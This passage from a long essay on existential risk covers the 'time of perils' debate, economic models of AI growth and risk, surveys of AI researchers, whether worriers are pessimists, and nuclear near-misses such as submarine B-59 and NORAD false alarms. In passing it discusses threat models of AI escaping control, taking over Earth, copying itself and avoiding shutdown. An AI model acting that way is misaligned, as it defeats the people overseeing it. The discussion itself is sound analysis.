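The low figures come mainly from assuming that the danger never ends. Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they invent powerful technology. On this hypothesis, existential risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one. If humanity survives this century, it gains a value of v for this century and an expected 999v from later ones, or 1,000v in total. The expected value today is therefore 0.8 × 1,000v, or 800v. Halving this century's risk raises it to 0.9 × 1,000v, or 900v. The gain of 100v is 200 times what the same cut would achieve if the risk were also 20% in every later century.

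The gain falls quickly if the danger lasts longer. With N dangerous centuries, the value of cutting this century's risk is

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × (value of the safe future).

The part before the plus sign can never exceed v. The rest can be enormous, but at 20% risk per century, each additional dangerous century reduces it by a fifth. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting the risk by 10%.

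| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

*High risk, low reward* compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do a lot to survive the weekend, because a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they might as well enjoy the time they have.

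### Why the danger might pass

People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will be even more powerful, so they need a reason to expect the risk to fall. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has gained strength before judgement, and thinks humanity could acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity.

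Thorstad objects that neither of them explains why this should happen soon or how it would reduce risk so much. On unity, he argues that if a country with a twentieth of the world's population joined a world government, the new government would protect at most twenty times as many people and so have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. But the proposed drop in risk, from 20% to 0.1%, is two-hundredfold. The comparison is loose, because nobody knows how much risk would fall if governments cared twenty times as much. His point about patience is stronger. Some countries have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, but voters are likely to reject a government much more patient than they are.

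Space settlement is a more concrete hope. It would help against natural risks such as asteroids, which are very unlikely to hit Earth and Mars in quick succession, but Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at only one in 10,000, against one in six for all existential risks together. Thorstad doubts that a few Martian colonists would be much of an obstacle to a machine able to take over the Earth, and thinks people able to make a virus that kills everyone here could probably send it to Mars. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but they are many millennia away, and if existential risk stays at 20% a century, humanity has about a one in 800 chance of lasting even three thousand years.

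The remaining hope is that AI itself will reduce the risk. In 2022 Carl Shulman, who with Elliott Thornley made the cost-benefit case for present-day Americans, listed seven reasons for expecting existential risk to approach zero within a few centuries (reproduced in the EA Forum's *Time of perils*). Some involve ordinary technology, such as cheap sensors and sterilisation that would stop engineered diseases. Others depend on AI that does what people intend, which could block hostile AI and police a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

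Thorstad left AI out of both versions of his paper because, he said, it raised too many questions to settle there. In a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the danger. He accepts that power would help a machine achieve many goals, but denies that this shows the machine would disempower humanity to get that power. He writes that money would help him achieve his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he cares about other people and the law. If he is right, the risk this century is lower than pessimists think, but that doesn't settle whether AI could protect people from other dangers.

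One can consistently believe that advanced AI is both the greatest danger and the way out of danger, just as an operation may kill a patient or cure them. But the solution Shulman describes requires a system of enforcement that nobody can ever overthrow. Such a system carries what Cremer and Kemp call "response risk", because if it permanently locked in a bad regime, it could itself be an existential catastrophe.

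### Who needs the hope

A longtermist doesn't have to be confident that the danger will pass. In the example above, someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance of a short time of perils, and otherwise expects a constant 20% risk, should value halving the present risk at about 10v. Nearly all of that value comes from the chance that the time of perils is short. Thorstad replies that doubt still reduces the stakes. If someone gives the hypothesis a probability of one in 100,000, the value of longtermist work falls by five orders of magnitude. He sees this as one of several discounts that might together defeat longtermism.

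One in 100,000 seems much too low, though. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. This is reasonable, since nobody knows what defences people will invent. The largest claims for priority depend on a real chance that the world will become very safe fairly soon and stay that way, so someone who expects each new technology to be as dangerous as the last can't make them.

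People who count only those alive today don't need this hope. On their view, a low risk in the year 3000 adds no value, so halving a 20% risk this century is worth ten times as much as halving a 2% risk. Pessimism about this century therefore strengthens their case. Thorstad says his arguments do little to challenge the kind of case Shulman and Thornley make.

Vanderbilt University's headline, *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), is misleading because Thorstad's result concerns how much survival is worth. He doesn't claim that hopeful people are better at achieving it.

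### How much risk growth would be worth

People alive today also stand to gain from dangerous technology. In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for growth. In the simplest version of his model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can stop whenever it likes, keep what it has gained and face no further risk.

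Society should keep accepting a 1% chance of losing everything in exchange for another 10% of consumption for as long as the gain is worth more than the risk. Jones assumes that a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. The 1% risk is then equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, so it is worth taking. As people get richer, they have more to lose and need extra goods less. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the risk then equals the 10% gain.

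How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called gamma. If gamma is 1, doubling someone's income always adds the same amount to their well-being, however rich they already are. Society should then stop using AI after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and the chance of extinction has reached 33%. If gamma is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is about 4%.

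So two societies facing the same technology and danger could reasonably make very different choices. Jones also finds that people would accept much larger risks if AI reduced deaths from disease, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. But the model describes a society that chooses together and shares the gains. A company that keeps much of the profit and bears only a tiny share of the danger would keep using the technology for longer than that society would.

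### Whether faster progress is safer

Jones assumes that stopping is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that stopping isn't safe if dangerous technology already exists. A world that froze its technology today would keep its nuclear weapons, and any constant annual risk, however small, eventually leads to catastrophe.

They first suppose that the risk in any year depends only on how advanced technology is. If the world needs 50 years to develop reliable defences and faces a 0.2% risk each year until then, the total risk is about 9.5%. Doubling the speed of all technological progress cuts the dangerous period to 25 years and the total risk to about 4.9%. If technology never becomes safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed. On these assumptions, faster progress either helps or makes no difference.

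They expect safety to improve as societies grow richer. A poor society accepts dangerous technology because it badly needs the goods, while a rich one has more to lose and can more easily afford precautions. Risk therefore rises for a while and then falls, which they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a pattern that some economists have found in pollution. In their main simulation, the risk is about 0.1% a year now and starts to fall around 2050, and humanity has a 65% chance of never destroying itself. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose several of the inputs for illustration, so the 65% isn't a forecast.

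The result holds only if precautions are effective enough that a society could become safer by holding its living standards steady and spending all further growth on safety. Gamma must also be above 1. If gamma is exactly 1, the value at which the society in Jones's model accepts a 33% risk, catastrophe is certain in the long run even under the best policy.

*High risk, low reward* discusses an earlier version of this argument, from a 2020 draft by Aschenbrenner, and ranks it among the best reasons to expect a time of perils. But Thorstad objected that the draft treated consumption as the source of risk, whereas pessimists mostly fear technology. He also doubted that governments would spend the right amount on safety. The 2024 paper largely answers the first objection by making technology the source of risk. The second still applies because Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who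 chooses the best policy, and they admit that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

Rivalry is one reason policy might be bad. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of the draft, argues that countries may build dangerous weapons, even if they are rich, because they fear conquest. Rivalry also explains the race between AI companies better than poverty does.

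The case for speed is also about technology as a whole, so it doesn't show that accelerating AI alone is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. Acceleration can then reduce the chance of survival to zero. They also say that their paper doesn't support leaving technology unregulated, a view they think some readers might find in Andreessen's manifesto. This is because growth helps partly by bringing severe regulation sooner.

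The effect of speed is less clear when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than having it. If every new AI model has the same chance of causing a disaster, releasing ten in one year is as dangerous as releasing them over ten years. But if haste makes each release riskier, going slower is safer. In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may easily be high.

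Two models from late 2026 apply both kinds of risk to AI. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, half of the danger comes from time spent at each level of capability and half from the steps between levels. Slower progress increases the first half but also gives safety researchers more time. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses the same division and starting point, a 75% chance of catastrophe if nobody slows down. That figure is an input, so neither model is evidence for it.

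In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. On those numbers, a year's pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 39%, plus whatever risk existing systems posed during the pause. This assumes that researchers learn as much that year from existing systems as they would from more powerful ones. If the important problems appear only in more powerful systems, the pause would achieve much less.

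## Whether people who worry are pessimists

Thorstad uses "pessimism" only to mean a forecast of high risk. Pinker and Andreessen also describe the people who make such forecasts. Pinker thinks they are prone to expect the worst, and Andreessen thinks they are hostile to technology itself. Worried people's own writing and surveys of AI researchers provide evidence on both claims.

### Hope for every technology but one

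Few people are gloomier about AI than Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about superintelligence. But in *Are you just pessimistic?*, on the book's website, they describe themselves as much more enthusiastic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering, nanotechnology, drug development and several other technologies. They think they are somewhat less worried than most people about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. They also believe in the goodness of humanity and think the future will probably be wonderful if people avoid wiping themselves out.

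They make an exception for AI smarter than people because other technologies don't think for themselves, plot ways to escape, or build even more powerful technology. They still have some hope, because they think humanity can stop AI development and, with a lot more time, could build superintelligence safely.

Yudkowsky and Soares call themselves "realists", which is weak evidence, since most people accused of pessimism would describe themselves kindly. Their list is better evidence because it contains specific opinions, some unusual among people who worry about extinction. Bostrom's 2002 ranking put the misuse of nanotechnology first, and Joy wanted to give up parts of that research. Yudkowsky's career also fits their account of themselves. He founded the institute in 2000, under another name, to build superintelligence as soon as possible, and turned to its dangers after concluding that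 a very intelligent machine would not automatically be good.

Yudkowsky and Soares also object to the idea that it is sensible to weigh the hopeful stories about AI against the gloomy ones and settle somewhere in the middle. A writer could invent hundreds of stories in which, two hundred years from now, there are exactly eight whales, all of them purple. Predicting that outcome would still be absurd, because it is very specific and nobody is steering the world towards it. They think a good outcome from superintelligence is similarly specific, because an AI could steer the future in many directions, most of them bad for people, and current methods give people little control over which one it takes.

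The comparison with purple whales works only if what an AI ends up pursuing is close to arbitrary. Thousands of engineers are trying to make AI do what people want, and customers abandon models that don't, whereas nobody is trying to produce purple whales. Yudkowsky and Soares think this effort shapes how a model behaves during training but doesn't determine what it will pursue once it is much more capable. They could be wrong, but their optimism about geothermal power isn't evidence either way.

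### Building the defences first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave a different answer to the charge of pessimism in his essay "My techno-optimism", published in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He praised what technology has done for human health and wealth, but argued that AI requires unusual care. He proposed "defensive acceleration", which means building protective technology faster. The name plays on "effective accelerationism", a movement that wants to speed up technology in general.

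Buterin proposes asking whether a technology makes it easier to attack people or to protect them, and putting money and talent into the protective kind. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, more secure software and tools that help people judge what they read online. This resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin puts more weight on keeping any single authority from controlling the defences. An air filter, unlike the "freedom tag" that Bostrom discussed, protects people without giving officials the power to watch them.

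It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. An AI that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs it, and a defender benefits only by repairing the flaws before an attacker uses them. Better air filters would also do little against a superintelligence that had many other ways to hurt people. For these reasons, Buterin, who calls himself a techno-optimist, considered stronger measures in a follow-up essay in January 2025. One was a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

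Many people who build AI have a similar mixture of hope and fear. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI "could help create a dramatically better future, but that outcome is not guaranteed". They feared that AI systems would soon take over AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. Because competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing that research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

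The statement is conditionally optimistic, and its request is fairly modest. The signatories wanted the option to slow down later, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want development to stop. People who dislike technology rarely take jobs at AI companies, so we can't tell from the statement how common such hope is among worried people in general. But the statement does make it hard to argue that only people hostile to technology worry about losing control of it.

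### Which kind of optimism leaves room for worry

In the critique of Pinker's chapter, Torres objected that dividing people into optimists and pessimists misdescribes the field. Several of its founders were transhumanists, who expected technology to transform human life for the better and feared extinction partly because it would prevent that. Torres has since criticized those hopes as well. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued in 2024 that such techno-optimism is based less on science than on a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics. Neither complaint would make much sense if people in the field disliked technology.

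Fisher and Severini suggest that it is more useful to divide people into those who think human-level AI will transform society and those who doubt that it can or will. The inventor Ray Kurzweil looks forward to a fusion of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s, while Bostrom fears that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, but both expect a transformation. The doubters' outlooks are just as mixed. Marcus thinks that doom scenarios are fantasies but that AI is already doing harm, so he is more hopeful than Bostrom about extinction and less hopeful than Kurzweil about nearly everything else. Calling people optimists or pessimists conflates how much they think AI will change with whether they think the change will be good.

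In his analysis of techno-optimism, Danaher defines optimism as the view that the good prevails over the bad, now or in the future. Improvement alone is not enough. If everyone in a miserable world received an extra ice cream each week and nothing else changed, the world would be slightly better, but nobody would have grounds for optimism. Some optimists about the future think the good will certainly prevail, others that it probably will, and others only that it could.

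Anyone who is certain that the good will prevail must deny that there is any existential risk. Danaher quotes Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who said of climate change in 2019 that "you can invent your way out of any box". That is false if some technology can cause a disaster from which nobody recovers. Danaher concludes that strong forms of techno-optimism are indefensible, because defending them would require knowledge that nobody has. He thinks a modest form may be defensible, which holds that a good future is possible and that people can help bring it about. He also suggests that believing in such a future may encourage people to work for it, and so make it more likely.

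The modest form of optimism fits most worried people well, since they would have little reason to work for a good future that was already guaranteed. On Danaher's terms, even Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%, could count as a fairly confident optimist if he expects things to go well otherwise. Others are much less confident. Alexander reports that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit, later gave a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches the human level, and that Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Danaher accepts that a mere possibility of success may not be enough to sustain optimism. It would be odd not to call Kokotajlo a pessimist about AI, however much he likes other technologies.

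### What AI researchers expect

Yudkowsky, Buterin and Kokotajlo are prominent partly because their views are unusual. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger group about the future of AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on the 2023 survey, which collected predictions from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals.

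Many AI researchers who expect AI to turn out well also see a substantial chance of catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that 68% of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. That group made up about a third of all respondents. Among the net pessimists, 59% thought an extremely good outcome had at least a 5% chance.

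Depending on how the researchers worded the question, 38% to 51% of everyone surveyed put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or higher. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% when respondents were asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity or leave it powerless in a way just as lasting and serious. The average was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave much larger numbers.

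AI Impacts published the results of the 2024 survey in September 2026. Alexander reports that it covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. He says that over half of them gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similar disempowerment, that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, and that these figures would probably be higher now. They may be, but it is hard to tell whether concern rose between 2023 and 2024, because one version of the question had already given a figure of 51% in 2023.

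*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. They don't necessarily expect AI to end badly, since somebody who thinks a slower approach would work may be quite hopeful.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained of "baseless speculation about human extinction", because the extinction questions named no mechanism and did not say what the AI could do or when it would exist. Grace replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. A researcher who answers 5% may be thinking of engineered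 viruses, runaway machines or nothing in particular, so the answers are poor evidence about the size of the risk but better evidence about whether researchers worry.

Even then, small percentages can mislead. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a 2025 forum post, describes an earlier Institute survey on human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but about one in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of a lightning strike. The lightning example may have pushed people towards tiny numbers, and a percentage scale may push them towards large ones. If AI researchers are similarly sensitive, far fewer of the net optimists might give extinction a 5% chance under a different format. This problem has much less effect on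 the finding that 72% wanted more safety research, because they were not estimating a probability.

Estimates also depend on who answers. At a public event at Harvard University about existential risk from AI, the audience's average estimate before the discussion was 50.5%, about three times the average among the researchers in the 2023 survey. The question was slightly different and was asked more than two years later, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event on the subject. Grace and colleagues contacted researchers because of their publications. Worried researchers may still have been more likely to reply, although the survey team took steps to reduce that bias and checked for it.

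### Where sceptics and worriers part

If the two sides differed mainly in how pessimistic they were, their arguments might show it. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the persuasion tournament, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them look for the sources of their disagreement. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The median forecast of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

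The participants searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. They focused on questions that people could check by 2030, such as whether AI systems would demonstrate the ability to copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Neither group moved far towards the other, and the participants expected the answer to one of their best questions to close only about one point of the twenty-point gap.

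The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, through a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction, and the sceptics gave 30%. The sceptics were therefore not especially optimistic about AI. They mainly doubted that a catastrophe would come this century, so the two groups disagreed about how fast AI will improve and how quickly societies can respond.

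Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar conclusion without bringing anyone together. They had several language models extract each guest's conclusions and premises from interviews on the computer scientist Lex Fridman's podcast. The models sorted the premises into five kinds: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Then they compared optimistic with pessimistic arguments to find claims that could not both be true. Two people checked the extracted arguments for a sample of thirty speakers.

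Disagreements about extinction are mostly about causes and forecasts. For example, Yann LeCun thinks worries about catastrophe are overstated, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to appear, as they have after earlier breakthroughs, including personal AI assistants that block manipulation much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy argues that people can recover from cybersecurity mistakes but would have no second chance after an existential failure.

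More data could in principle show whether LeCun or Yampolskiy is right about the speed of progress, but it would be unlikely to settle the disagreement about AI companions. The entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda cites reductions in loneliness among people who talk to them. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute the measurements, but he questions whether comfort from an artificial partner is the kind of good that matters.

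The study also bears on Pinker's complaint that people who fear AI add one dubious step after another. Pessimistic conclusions rested on only slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47. Some of the premises were also separate reasons for the same conclusion, which make an argument stronger. Within each topic, the two sides relied on a similar mix of facts, forecasts and values.

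Koçak and colleagues analysed only the reasons people gave in public, which they say may differ from the private reasoning behind an opinion. A gloomy person who finds failure easy to imagine might sincerely express that gloom as a forecast about how failures happen, and the models would classify it as a forecast. So the study can show that the stated disagreement is open to evidence, but it can't rule out that mood influences what each side finds plausible.

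Expectations about AI respond to events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that both groups expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier. Their temperaments are unlikely to have changed much in that time.

### Whether mood explains the worry

The best evidence for a link between worry and temperament comes from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most prominent people who worry. Fisher and Severini report that in 2023 he attributed the difference between utopian and pessimistic views of technology to disposition and mood. He said his own concern about existential risk came from being "mildly depressed".

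Psychologists have good reasons to take such a remark seriously. In "Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk" (1983), Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a short account of a tragic death and then estimate how often Americans die of various causes. The story raised their estimates for unrelated causes about as much as for related ones. A happy story lowered their estimates for all causes. In "Fear, Anger, and Risk" (2001), Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner studied more lasting dispositions and found that fearful people made more pessimistic estimates of risk, while angry people made more optimistic ones. An unpleasant disposition can therefore make someone underestimate a danger as well as exaggerate it.

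These studies concerned illness, accidents and ordinary life events, so applying them to extinction is a guess. If the guess is right, a bad mood should raise a person's estimates of many dangers at once. Some worried people fit that pattern, fearing most of a long list of possible catastrophes. Yudkowsky and Soares don't fit it if they really are less worried than average about nuclear war and climate change. Ord is also selective, since he thinks AI is much more dangerous than nuclear war.

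Mood also doesn't explain changes of mind well. Hinton worked on neural networks for decades before he began warning about them in 2023. He said then that he had come to think digital minds might learn better than brains do, partly because many copies of a program can immediately share what each has learned. Mild depression might explain why that idea frightened him more than it frightened LeCun, who knows the same technology and isn't worried, but it wouldn't explain why he became frightened when he did.

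Hinton's mood is not a reason to believe him either. In 1979 the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students to press a button and judge how much control they had over a light. Depressed students were better at recognising when they had none, while others tended to overestimate their control. The idea that depressed people see the world more realistically became popular, but Amelia Dev and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in 2022.

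A forecast can be true whatever the forecaster's temperament. An anxious engineer who says a bridge will fall may have calculated the load correctly, and another engineer can check the calculation without asking how she feels. People can check Hinton's point about copies sharing what they learn, and Pinker's arguments, in the same way. LeCun's financial interest in AI doesn't make his forecasts false either.

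A forecaster's temperament matters more when there is little evidence or analysis to check. If an engineer has only glanced at a bridge and says it looks unsafe, it is reasonable to ask whether she says that about most bridges. Many probabilities of doom are closer to a glance than to a calculation, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. A forecaster's general gloom is a reason to lower such an estimate, just as general cheerfulness is a reason to raise an unsupported 0.1%.

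Nobody knows how large the correction for mood should be, but a moderate one would often change little in practice. Alexander reports that Hinton put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. If mood exaggerated those figures tenfold, the corrected range would be 1% to 5%. In Jones's baseline model, 1% is still enough to justify heavy spending on safety. A hundredfold correction would matter much more, because it would reduce the lower figure to 0.1%, at which spending nothing is optimal in the same model. But Johnson and Tversky's experiments give no reason to expect mood to exaggerate a risk that much.

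## Nuclear false alarms and crises, and the people who judged them

Forecasts of AI disasters have almost no historical record to draw on, but nuclear weapons have existed for more than eighty years. No country has used one in war since 1945, but several times a warning system reported an attack that wasn't happening, or an officer wrongly believed that a war had started. It is hard to tell how dangerous these events were, because governments kept the details secret for decades and the surviving witnesses contradict each other.

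### The Chatham House list

*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London think tank Chatham House, lists thirteen incidents of "near nuclear use".

| Date | Incident | Cause, according to the list |
|---|---|---|
| October 1962 | Soviet submarines near Cuba | Miscommunication |
| 27 October 1962 | Britain readies its nuclear forces | Escalating conflict |
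| 27 October 1962 | An American spy plane strays over the Soviet Union | Escalating conflict and miscommunication |
| 22 November 1962 | A spy's emergency signal falsely warns of a Soviet attack | Espionage |
| October 1973 | Israel discusses a nuclear demonstration | Escalating conflict |
| 9 November 1979 | A simulated attack appears on American warning screens | Exercise tape |
| 3 June 1980 | American screens show missiles that don't exist | Faulty computer chip |
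| 25 September 1983 | Soviet satellites report five American missiles | Technical error |
| 7–11 November 1983 | NATO holds the exercise Able Archer 83 | Misperception of an exercise |
| 18–21 August 1991 | Coup plotters seize the Soviet president's nuclear briefcase | Loss of command structure |
| 25 January 1995 | Russian radar detects a Norwegian research rocket | Mistaken identity |
| May–June 1999 | India and Pakistan fight at Kargil | Escalating conflict |
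| December 2001–October 2002 | India and Pakistan mass troops over Kashmir | Escalating conflict |

Lewis and colleagues looked for cases in which someone contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so because of misjudgement or misperception. They left out accidents with the weapons. They also left out the Berlin crisis of 1961, because they thought each side was deliberately hedging against the other rather than misreading it.

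Some of their entries fit this description poorly. An Israeli government aide later testified that in 1973 the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked for permission to prepare a nuclear demonstration and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. In this account, nobody misread a signal or came close to firing a weapon.

Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who worked for British and American intelligence, had a code to warn of an imminent Soviet attack: two telephone calls a minute apart, with three short breaths in each. The calls came in 1962, after the Soviets had arrested him. Gervase Cowell, the head of British intelligence in Moscow, guessed correctly that the Soviets had broken the code, and didn't pass the warning to London.

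The list is also incomplete, because Lewis and colleagues found little public information about incidents in China or North Korea. They also warned against treating Britain and the United States as especially prone to error, since they release more documents than most countries. For six of the incidents, enough evidence now exists to examine what people saw, what they decided, and what else would have had to go wrong before anyone used a nuclear weapon.

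### Submarine B-59

In October 1962 the United States was blockading Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from the island. Four Soviet diesel submarines had left the Arctic for Cuba on 1 October. According to the National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, each carried one torpedo with a nuclear warhead. Lewis and colleagues say each carried three. The US Navy didn't know the submarines had nuclear torpedoes.

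The submarines were not designed for tropical water. A crew member's diary published by the National Security Archive (2012) describes extreme heat, a lack of fresh air, skin rashes and men losing 30–40% of their weight. The captains had spoken instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and broke the hull.

On 24 October the American navy announced that it would signal a submerged submarine to surface by dropping four or five harmless charges. The State Department sent this notice to Moscow, but the Soviet captains later said they never received it. On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the crisis, American destroyers dropped such charges near the Soviet submarine B-59. The submarine surfaced that evening, according to a ship's log.

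In the best-known account of what happened aboard, Captain Valentin Savitsky heard the underwater explosions, couldn't reach Moscow by radio and decided that war had begun. Vadim Orlov, head of the submarine's radio intercept team, remembered him shouting, "We will die, but we will sink them all". Lewis and colleagues add that three senior officers had to agree before B-59 could fire the torpedo. One of them, Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, talked Savitsky out of firing it. In popular retellings, this became a vote in which Arkhipov alone blocked the launch.

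Arkhipov's own account doesn't mention a vote. He gave it at a conference in Moscow on 14 October 1997, in his only known public statement about the incident, and the National Security Archive published it in English in 2022. He said the danger came after B-59 had surfaced to charge its batteries. He and Savitsky climbed the conning tower, the small tower on top of the hull, and met powerful searchlights, bursts of cannon fire and American aircraft flying 20 to 30 metres above them. Savitsky was blinded and couldn't understand what was happening. Arkhipov said a commander in that position could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and that once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at it or past it.

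He presented this as a hypothetical, and said only that after a couple of minutes "it became clear" that the fire was going past the boat. He did not mention his own part in calming Savitsky, and he used the word "nuclear" only when quoting a newspaper headline. He regarded the article, which drew on interviews with Orlov, as part of an effort to disgrace the Soviet armed forces.

The missing part comes mainly from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines. In a 2012 interview he said Savitsky did order an urgent dive and call for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get down quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, and called him back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. B-59 signalled to the Americans to stop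 their provocations, and the next day it dived and escaped.

This reconstruction is more detailed than the story of the vote, but parts of it are second-hand. Ketov wasn't aboard. Three crew members, including Orlov, confirmed that Savitsky called for the torpedo, but none of them was on the tower to see what followed. The report the submarine commanders drafted in December 1962 doesn't mention the incident. Savitsky died before the 1997 conference, which left Arkhipov as the only living witness to the scene on the tower.

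The rule about three officers may still have been real. If it was, Savitsky would have needed Arkhipov's consent even after getting down the stairs. An order to prepare a torpedo also doesn't prove that a captain meant to fire it. Captain Nikolai Shumkov of B-130, another of the submarines, ordered his torpedoes readied during a similar encounter, mainly because he feared the political officer aboard would report him for reluctance.

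The National Security Archive concludes that Savitsky came close to using the weapon, though it also complains of "sensationalist accounts". That seems fair. The danger was serious because the weapon was already aboard and could be used without an order from Moscow. If Savitsky had fired, President Kennedy would have had to decide how to answer a nuclear attack on American ships.

### Two American false alarms

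By the late 1970s the United States used two kinds of sensor to watch for missiles. Satellites detected the heat of rocket motors soon after launch, and radars then tracked the missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), explains that the two could be checked against each other because they detected different physical effects. A fire or a reflection might look like a rocket motor to a satellite, but it would not show up on radar as an object flying towards Chicago.

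The data went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and to the Pentagon and a reserve command post. All three also received some of the satellite and radar data directly.

When something looked odd, the duty officers held a conference. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences and 78 to examine signals that might have been threatening. If the head of NORAD thought a threat possible, senior commanders joined a "threat assessment conference". This happened four times between January 1979 and June 1980. The last stage was a "missile attack conference" that included the president, and nobody had called one by October 1980.

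On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) reports that NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live displays. NORAD's commander later said that the exact failure "could not be replicated". His staff had wanted a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money.

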